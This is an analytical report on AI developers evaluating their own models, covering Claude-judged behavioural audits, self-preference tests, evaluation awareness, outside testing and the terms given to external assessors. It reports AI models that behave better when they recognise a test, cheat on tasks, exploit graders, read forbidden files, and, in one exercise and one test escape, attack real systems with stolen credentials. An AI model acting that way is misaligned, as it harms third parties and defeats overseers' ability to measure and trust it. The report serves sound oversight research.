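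The experts were therefore wrong by more than five years about the one part of their answer that anyone could check. By their own reasoning, they should also have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3 towards 1.5 per cent. They thought safeguards could undo most of such an increase. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4 per cent if there were also protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

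Those percentages are almost impossible to test, because even fifty years without such an epidemic would barely favour one figure over the other. The chance of that happening is 86 per cent if the annual risk is 0.3 per cent, and 47 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent.

Given this record, a model panel's agreement with human experts is weak evidence that the panel is accurate. The record also doesn't show that a model panel would do better, because the study didn't include one, and a model could easily have picked up the experts' error about timing.

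### From benchmarks to real attacks

The argument for Scalable Delphi also requires that models that accurately estimate benchmark scores can accurately estimate real attacks. Predicting a missing benchmark score has little in common with predicting how criminals will behave. This same gap divided the human groups in the pilot. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that benchmarks leave out defenders' responses and practical obstacles, and that their tests are not definitive proof.

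The risk models have gaps that better estimators wouldn't fill. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences stay the same. Neither of their benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on it. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Using them to set priorities is still risky when the estimates come from one language model, because its errors may be larger for some kinds of attack than for others.

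Murray and colleagues recommend more direct measurements, such as comparing how well people do a step with and without AI. These studies are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on a state's best hackers. They also measure only existing AI, which is why the researchers wanted estimates for stronger systems.

Judged by Cybench scores, those stronger systems now exist. The 2025 study took a score of 55 per cent as the state of the art and treated an AI that could reliably do every task as hypothetical. The revised *Scalable Delphi* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 93 per cent. Researchers could now compare the estimates for that level of capability with records of ransomware attacks. Unreported attacks and improved defences would make the comparison less exact, but the panels' estimates of the number of attempts, 8,370 and 157,500 a year, are so far apart that even rough records might rule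 one out.

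## Claude models audit the behaviour of new Claude models

*Scalable Delphi* used simulated panels to estimate what criminals could do with an AI system. Developers also need to know what a new model might do on its own, such as lying to a user about unfinished work or exceeding its permissions. At Anthropic, other Claude models do much of the testing for such behaviour. One plays the people and software that the new model interacts with, and another reads the transcript and scores the new model's behaviour.

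### Scenario, investigator, judge

Anthropic calls this an automated behavioural audit. For Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026, the audit had about 2,600 sessions. In each session, an investigator model acts out a written scenario with the new model. The investigator writes the new model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results when the new model uses a tool such as email. A judge model then reads and scores the transcript.

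Suppose the scenario is about a bookkeeping assistant at a building firm, and the investigator plays a finance director who wants an invoice backdated and says the auditors have agreed. If the new model refuses, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. If the new model backdates the invoice, the judge should give it high scores for helping with fraud and for accepting a claim of permission it could not verify. High scores are bad on most of the several dozen scales.

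The system card for Opus 4.8 names two investigators, Claude Mythos Preview and a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4.7. The helpful-only version has no safeguards, so it is presumably less likely to refuse to play a fraudster.

The audit has since grown, and in September 2026 Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on Claude Mythos 5.1, based on some 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. In many sessions the model could use real tools on an isolated computer, and a few started from records of real work inside the company. The investigators were Claude Mythos 5, the previous model in the same line, and its helpful-only version. Mythos 5 was also the judge. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes an audit of the same size for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour.

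The judge scores nearly every transcript on every scale, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic made such a comparison in its launch announcement for Mythos 5, where it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called that model its most aligned to date on the audit.

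An average can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 10, and a model scores 1 in 99 per cent of sessions and 10 in the rest. Its average is 1.09. If the next model fails twice as often, its average rises only to 1.18. If the judge misses half of the new model's failures because it shares that model's blind spot, the average stays at 1.09 and the two models look equally safe.

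### Does Claude go easy on Claude?

Anthropic tests for self-preference by having a model score transcripts and checking whether the scores improve when the model is told that Claude wrote them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a difference of under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

That is small relative to the scale but not to the difference between the invented averages above, which is only 0.09. Still, a judge that takes 0.2 off every Claude model's score would not change the comparison between two Claude models, though it would distort one between Claude and another company's model.

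The September system card, however, reports that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's work, which had not been true of any model since Opus 4.7. This did not affect Mythos 5.1's own audit, because Mythos 5 was the judge, but it would matter if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to judge later models. The card's wording implies that Opus 4.7 was lenient too, and Anthropic had used Opus 4.7 to score how well Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, the document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

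The audit results do not look like crude favouritism. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 judged every model in that comparison, as a fair comparison would require, it rated itself worse than the other two.

Critics of same-family judges also worry that two models with similar training may overlook the same problems. The label test cannot settle whether they do, because it changes only what the judge is told about the author and so measures favouritism. If both models miss the same problems, their agreement would be poor evidence that the new model is safe. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic acknowledged that scores from Opus 4.7 might carry that model's biases, but it relied on the label test as evidence that the effect was small.

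One result from September counts against the strongest version of this criticism. Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 as more willing than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims of permission, and about as willing as Mythos 5 itself. A judge can evidently recognise a fault in a transcript even if it often commits the same fault in its own work. But this fault has a written definition and its own scale. Claude judges would probably do worse on faults that nobody at Anthropic had thought to define, which are the ones an audit most needs to find.

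### When the model recognises the test

A model under audit may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The audit would then measure the model's behaviour under test, which may differ from its behaviour in normal use. This problem does not arise when a model rates a job's exposure to AI or grades an essay, because neither the job nor the essay changes in response to being evaluated.

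Claude models have become better at telling tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own tests on Opus 4.8 before release. When asked, Opus 4.8 could distinguish test transcripts from records of real use with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for Opus 4.7.

Recognising a test is harmless if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of whether it does. A judge model scored readings taken from inside the network during the audit for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per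 cent for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, so cheema argues that readers cannot tell how far to adjust their confidence in the audit.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment which suggests that the effect can be large. The experiment used Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task designed to tempt it to cheat, Fable 5.2 did so in 34 per cent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

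If the effect is general, even comparisons between models become unreliable. Suppose two models both cheat 34 per cent of the time at work and 7 per cent of the time when they recognise a test. The older one recognises 40 per cent of tests, and the newer one recognises 80 per cent:

older model: 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 34 = 23 per cent

newer model: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34 = 12 per cent

The newer model appears to cheat about half as often, although both models would behave identically in real work. Even an impartial judge that scored every transcript correctly would report this false improvement.

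Researchers have tried to get around this by changing the model's internal activity. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic weakened the internal patterns associated with recognising a test and ran the model again. Deception, important omissions and cooperation with misuse all increased moderately. Anthropic took this to mean that recognising a test may make the model a little more honest and thorough. But the researchers also weakened a meaningless pattern as a control, and in one case this reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as weakening the test-related patterns did. Some of the changes may therefore come from disturbing the network, regardless of which pattern is weakened.

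A model's internal activity can also reveal things that are missing from its written reasoning. In about 0.1 per cent of Opus 4.8's training episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about how to satisfy a grader, in ways that departed from the task's purpose. A tool that translates internal activity into words found signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader in about 0.5 per cent of sampled episodes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second depends on how researchers prompt the tool and includes some cases that Anthropic considers benign.

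Examining a model's internal activity is the best answer so far to the objection about same-family judges, because it provides a different kind of evidence from a transcript. This answer is incomplete because a model often interprets the activity. In the Mythos 5.2 measure, a judge model decided which readings were connected to a choice. If that judge tends to overlook some motive in transcripts, it may also overlook it in a description of the network's activity.

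### What outside testers found

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then normal in AISI's tests, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The rate in ordinary use should be far lower, but the behaviour was serious, and Anthropic acknowledges in the September system card that outside testers, not its own evaluations, caught it.

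AISI then recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why this had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

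So a model that believes it is in a test may behave worse, although Fable 5.2 behaved better. This makes the 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 hard to interpret without knowing whether the belief improved or worsened its behaviour. A judge scoring the transcript might also excuse an attack because the model thought nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, partly because the model can have bad reasons for thinking so.

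Four weeks after AISI published its first report on the incident, Anthropic published the card in which Mythos 5 judged Mythos 5.1. The incident gives reasons both to trust and to doubt Mythos 5 as a judge. It could often say, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, so it may be better at judging conduct than its own conduct implies. But it also accepted poor arguments that a situation was unreal, and it might accept the same arguments when it reads them in another model's transcript. Researchers could test this by giving it transcripts that contain such arguments and comparing its scores with those of human experts.

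Replacing Mythos 5 with another company's model might not help with this weakness, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from several developers. Adding other companies' models as judges would still help with faults specific to Claude.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. It initially missed the fourth because it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed the set of transcripts containing that case. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR.

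The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is encouraging, but four is a small sample, and a search that catches only three-quarters of such incidents would still find all four about 32 per cent of the time. The four also came from tests built by a single partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble any incidents the search missed.

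In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the recently disclosed incidents. Outside testing has continued to find smaller problems. A partner testing Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of trials the model had read files it was not supposed to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same without anyone noticing. Anthropic rates this incident as low severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test.

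### Blind spots and human readers

The September card lists known weaknesses in Anthropic's audit. Simulated situations may not unfold as real ones would, and flaws in a simulated computer can reveal that the situation is a test. The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks, tasks that are impossible within the rules, and several AI systems working together. Most sessions are in English, so the averages understate misbehaviour that is more common in other languages.

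Better scenarios could fix most of these problems, but rare behaviour is harder to detect. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found some kinds of rule-breaking in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. If a behaviour occurs in 1 session in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions will miss it about two times in three. Many of the scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour, which should improve the odds of catching it, but nobody can say by how much if the behaviour has never been seen.

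For the assessment as a whole, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts, chosen by several methods. This is a good way to find surprises. To learn how often the judge is wrong, they would also need to score a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Even if they agreed with the judge on all of 300 random transcripts, the judge could still be wrong on 1 per cent of the 4,100 sessions, or 41 of them. In its description of the audit, Anthropic does not report how often human readers agreed with the judge.

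Early in Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic staff reading transcripts found one problem that models had missed. Some exercises in which Mythos 5.1 operated a computer rewarded it for taking shortcuts it should not have taken. Anthropic had checked these exercises with older, less capable models, which failed to find some of the shortcuts. A fuller check flagged about half of the computer exercises. Anthropic has since found that older models catch more of these shortcuts when given much more computing time and better instructions, so the failure was partly due to how it had used them.

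But an automated grader can catch cheating that a person misses. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tests, the grader marked some of its solutions as cheating. peralice found Fable 5.2's explanations persuasive and at first assumed that the grader had a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the code used different numbers from the ones Fable 5.2 had described.

### Testing the auditors on a known flaw

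A more direct way to test an auditor is to train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then have the auditor examine it without being told what is wrong. This is one of the few ways to get ground truth about an audit, because the researchers planted the fault and know what the auditor should find.

Planting faults in a model works best for faults that researchers can imagine, which are also the faults most likely to have their own scale. An ordinary planted fault also would not test the same-family objection, because the judge would not share the fault. To test that objection, researchers could train the same fault into both the judge and the model under test, then count how many cases the judge still catches. A large drop compared with an unaltered judge would support the critics.

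Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses the company's experience with adversarially designed training as one of four grounds for believing that its models have no severe and pervasive misalignment that it has missed. The report concludes from that experience that such a flaw is "somewhat unlikely". The other three grounds are the company's experience with earlier models, the way it trained the current ones, and the alignment assessment that includes the audit. Each ground alone supports a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic judges that all four together make such a flaw "very unlikely".

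Combining evidence in this way is reasonable if the four grounds would fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is about 0.8 per cent. If a single blind spot in Claude judges would cause all four misses, the chance is still 30 per cent. The real figure is probably in between, because Claude models help to read the transcripts for much of this evidence but did not supply all of it.

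### Claude repairs its own tests

Claude Opus 4.6 had a more direct influence on its own evaluation. In the model's February 2026 system card, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it in this way. The company did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, given what it knew of the model's tendencies. But it expected the problem to grow more important as models improve and staff accept code changes they do not fully understand.

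That reasoning is partly circular, because some of what Anthropic knew about the model's tendencies came from testing it. The reasoning is still plausible, since staff had also seen Opus 4.6 in everyday use.

This can go wrong even if the model is not misaligned. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and the model passes 300, fails 140, and the other 60 crash. If crashes count as failures, the score is 60 per cent. If a hurried repair makes the software skip them, the score is 300/440, or 68 per cent. Either rule might be defensible, but somebody should choose it deliberately, and a person who approves the repair without reading it will not know there was a choice. Running an older model through the test before and after each repair would expose many such changes, because the older model's score should not change without a good reason.

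### Claude reviews the report

Anthropic also has a Claude model review its account of these tests before publication. For the September card, the reviewer was Mythos 5, which had also judged the audit. It received a nearly finished draft of the alignment section and access to many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment. Anthropic asked it to look for material misrepresentations and missing concerns, and to write a short opinion for publication. It also asked Mythos 5 not to read discussions of earlier reviews, so that they would not influence its opinion.

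Mythos 5 called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary". The figures it checked matched the underlying data, including one comparison that staff had corrected after finding a bug. Its reservations were about what the draft left out:

- Staff had grouped the incident in which Fable 5.1 read forbidden files with two other observations, which the draft covered only in aggregate.
- The draft did not mention a borderline audit result about sensitive content, which was within the margin of error.
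- The list of blind spots left out some gaps that staff had discussed, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

Anthropic published a reply agreeing with the broad conclusions. The company could not describe the two other observations without permission from the outside partners who had made them, and it considered both less worrying than the incident it had reported. It regarded the difficulty with rare behaviours as a permanent limit of this kind of testing. It had left out the borderline result because it was within the margin of error.

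Mythos Preview had reviewed the Opus 4.8 card in the same way. It found the assessment mostly accurate but noted, among other things, that no test checked whether the model was gaming its training. The August *Risk Report* also contains a review by Claude.

The reservations in these reviews are more useful than the praise. When Mythos 5 points to an omission, staff can look it up. Anthropic's reply confirmed that the two observations existed, and readers outside the company would otherwise not have heard of them. Those readers cannot check the judgement "accurate", and "unusually candid" implies a comparison with other reports that the task did not include. Mythos 5 also had a kind of stake in the result, because the draft relied on scores Mythos 5 had given as a judge.

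The task suits a language model fairly well, because Mythos 5 had to compare a draft with a written record that a person would need a long time to read. A reviewer from another company's model family could do the same work with less risk of sharing the judge's blind spots, but Anthropic would have to let a competitor's model read its internal discussions. Any model doing this comparison can only find differences between what staff wrote to one another and what they published. If the audit missed a fault and nobody at Anthropic noticed it, the draft and the Slack messages would agree.

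## When the developer chooses the method

Anthropic chose Mythos 5 to review its September report, decided which Slack channels the model could search and told it what to look for. Those decisions could bias the review even if Mythos 5 were perfectly fair. This problem is separate from bias in the judge, which produces wrong scores no matter who uses it. A company with a stake in the result can get a flattering score even from good judges by choosing which one to use and which scores to publish.

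The two problems often occur together. For example, OpenAI staff co-wrote the study behind the 2023 job scores, OpenAI built graders for HealthBench and GDPval from its own models, and Anthropic had Claude models audit new Claude models. The problems need different remedies because human labels can correct a biased judge, but not a selection made before anyone outside the company saw the results.

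### Seven choices

A developer that tests its own model usually makes all of these choices:

| Choice | How it could favour the developer |
|---|---|
| Question | Asking whether a model can replace a researcher, not how much it speeds researchers up |
| Test set | Leaving out a kind of task on which the model does badly |
| Judge | Using a grader that happens to like the model's style |
| Threshold | Defining "dangerous" as slightly more than the model can do |
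| Time of testing | Testing an early version, or finishing the tests after the release |
| Access for outsiders | Giving evaluators a few days, or only the version with safeguards |
| Publication | Reporting the tests that went well |

There can be a good reason for any of these. But several options are usually defensible, and the developer can often see which one gives the best number before it has to decide.

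Suppose a developer's new model and a rival's are equally good, so a perfect judge would give each of them half the wins. The developer tries five respected judge models. None of them favours any company on average, but each has tastes that help or hurt this particular model by a few points:

| Judge | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model's win rate | 45% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 55% |

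The developer truthfully reports the 55 per cent result, the use of judge E and that judge's high agreement with human raters. The five judges are right on average, so the whole 5-point error comes from the developer's choice of judge.

If the judges' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of five scores will be 4.7 points too high on average, and the highest of ten will be 6.2 points too high. Adding judges therefore makes the result more misleading if the developer picks the highest score, although it would make an average more accurate. A developer with five judges that can also choose between three test sets and two scoring rules has 30 combinations, and the highest of 30 independent results would be about 8 points too high. Real combinations overlap, so their results are not independent and the true figure would be lower.

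This can happen without anyone intending it. A team is more likely to look for a bug in the judge's prompt after a disappointing score than after a good one. Naming the judge before running the test would prevent this, as would publishing all five scores.

Drug companies have paid for trials of their own products for decades, so medical researchers have been able to measure the effects of sponsorship. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual checks for badly run trials did not explain the difference. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues examined company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Ninety per cent favoured the sponsor's drug, so which of two drugs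 appeared better could depend on who paid for the trial. Heres and colleagues pointed to choices such as the doses, the patients admitted and the wording of the results. An AI developer makes similar choices about the prompt, test set and headline, although the effect in AI may differ in size.

### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics on which models improved much faster than forecasters expected, and OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch AI can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

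Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only ahead of OpenAI's o3 announcement that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch accepts some of the blame, because the contract did not stop it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

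OpenAI has said that it did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing supports this, since work on the problems seems to have begun only around September 2024. Epoch added in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and one commenter replied that Epoch should get the agreement in writing.

A company that owns a benchmark can exploit it in subtler ways than training on the answers. It can see which kinds of mathematics the test covers, try different settings in private, and announce a score only when it likes the result. OpenAI's rivals could not do the same without its permission.

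In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the holdout set did not solve the problem because OpenAI would still have the questions. He thought the proper test was on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He is right that a rich company could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. Withholding the solutions makes cheating more expensive and easier to expose, but not impossible.

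The best-known discrepancy can be explained without cheating. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored about 25 per cent, but when Epoch tested the released version in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing time, better software around the model or a different subset of the problems. Both figures could be accurate results from different tests, but OpenAI chose the test that produced the more famous figure.

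### The risk report that Anthropic did not write

In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. It did not write a new report for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. According to the model's system card, this was because Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview", so the existing assessment of Mythos Preview would cover it.

That argument works only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in any way that matters to the risk. The card reports two chemical and biological tests on which Opus 4.8 did better, both of which Anthropic discounted. One involved getting orders for genetic material past a supplier's screening, and the other making predictions about RNA.

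Anthropic may have been right not to write a new report on the risk. A slightly weaker model that has a 20 per cent chance of scoring higher on any one test will lead on about two tests in ten. Anthropic also ran the tests, published the awkward results and carried out a full behavioural audit, so it skipped only a new argument about the risk. But it also decided which results counted as an advance, and a new report would have taken time and invited more scrutiny.

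Anthropic had also reworded its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, a change it calls a clarification. The old wording covered a model that could help attackers "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. Under the new wording, the model has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of one of a few world-leading specialists.

The new wording looks more demanding. A model that saved a group of attackers months of work without replacing a leading specialist would arguably cross the old threshold but not the new one. One argument for the change is that almost any textbook "helps" to some degree, and a threshold that vague is hard to apply. Anthropic could answer the suspicion by publishing its verdict on Opus 4.8 under both wordings, since the verdict under the new wording alone doesn't show whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

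### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a report in late August. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it.

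ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations, but told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR.

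*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the researchers' accounts, which appear in a joint letter and in posts. Korbak says that communicating with METR was part of the job, and that OpenAI verbally gave the way Korbak did it as the reason for the dismissal. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni, who worked on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. They deny leaking concerns to a news site about monitoring the company's Astra model.

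Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers are describing what they were told in private. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information rule while helping an evaluator in good faith. Either way, OpenAI's staff know that METR's main contact lost his job and says METR was the reason. Unless OpenAI explains which disclosures broke the rules, some employees will probably tell evaluators less.

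### What OpenAI lets outsiders see

The letter's authors feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations whose staff would work with the company's internal systems.

The second fear is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. By comparison, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many of the company's Slack channels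 for the review of the model's system card. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make its assessments deeper.

The terms differ between the organisations:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI selected the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
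- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.
- Goodfire will study the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

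Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about who controls what. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce receives computing and workspace but takes no payment, and it keeps editorial control. It will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests caught deception reliably in released models but missed it in a stronger internal one, Transluce's public report could include only the results for the released models. The complete version would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce could say publicly that restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers would not learn how.

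OpenAI has some influence over the questions as well. In September, it published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly accept such delays so that attackers can't use a flaw before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is about a company's judgement and there is nothing to fix.

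### The case for letting developers do it

Somebody has to test a model before its release, and until then only the developer has it. The developer also knows how it trained the model, and can run tests that outsiders can't afford. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model would become if a skilled attacker retrained it to help with biological or cyber attacks. This took equipment and expertise that are rare outside the major laboratories, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and invited outsiders to criticise its method. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and gave reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

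Some secrecy is also reasonable. A full account of how a model helped with a dangerous biological task could itself help an attacker.

OpenAI's published contract terms require assessors to get its written approval before they publish their work, and treat anything they learn from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Even so, an assessor who hopes for another contract may prefer not to embarrass OpenAI.

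Developers sometimes publish results against their own interest. OpenAI's GDPval paper ranked one of Anthropic's Claude models first, and Anthropic disclosed that outside testers had caught serious misbehaviour that its own tests had missed. Such disclosures are good evidence that a company does not hide everything, but they can't show what share of its bad news it publishes, because only the company knows the total.

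### A report with two sets of reviewers

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (Anthropic, 2025) is a more reassuring example. Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team to review the argument, and published both reviews.

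Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they might reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse AI. Both sets of reviewers saw the full text and gave their views on whether the removals were appropriate. METR also received documents on why Anthropic believed the model was below its next autonomy threshold, and details of how training might have discouraged the model from revealing harmful thoughts in its written reasoning.

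This access mattered because Anthropic's confidence rested partly on the claim that Opus 4 was not a dramatic step up from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model it had already observed in wide use. METR could see the estimated difference in computing power between the two models, but the public version leaves it out, so other readers have to trust Anthropic that the step was small.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but had disagreements with the evidence and reasoning behind it. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says that the report's authors largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the differences. They published without waiting for consensus, which seems the better choice because a negotiated text could have hidden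 the disagreements from readers.

This was an easy case in some respects. Opus 4 was below the threshold at which Anthropic expected to need such a report, so a bad review would not have blocked a release. The model had also been on sale for months. By the time the reviewers finished, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. Those models were better at noticing when they were being tested, which Anthropic called a warning sign for its methods.

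The report also stated in advance what would cast doubt on its conclusions. One example was a new model whose reasoning had improved as much as that of leading models did in three months of early 2025. A condition that specific leaves a company less room than "does not advance the capability frontier" to decide later that a new model needs no new report.

Later reviews produced a sharper disagreement. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about automated research if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It recommended a larger staff survey with more detailed answer options. Anthropic's staff might well have missed the weakness in this evidence, because people who already believe a conclusion have less reason to examine the argument for it.

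METR has also become more systematic in assessing Anthropic's redactions. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons for them, how material they were, and how they balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency.

Anthropic could still have chosen a more sympathetic reviewer, or none. A speaker in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* explained that the company avoided calling the report a "safety case" because in other industries the term implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. Without agreed methods, the outcome of a review depends a lot on who the reviewer is.

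### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now affect how the largest developers use outside evaluators:

| Rules | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who picks the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Yes for signatories' highest-risk models, with exceptions | The developer | The developer, in practice |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No, but developers must disclose how they used outsiders | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, unless the evaluator declines payment |
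| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, unless the evaluator declines payment |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes, an annual independent audit from 2028 | The developer, if Illinois follows the usual model for company audits | The developer, on the same assumption |

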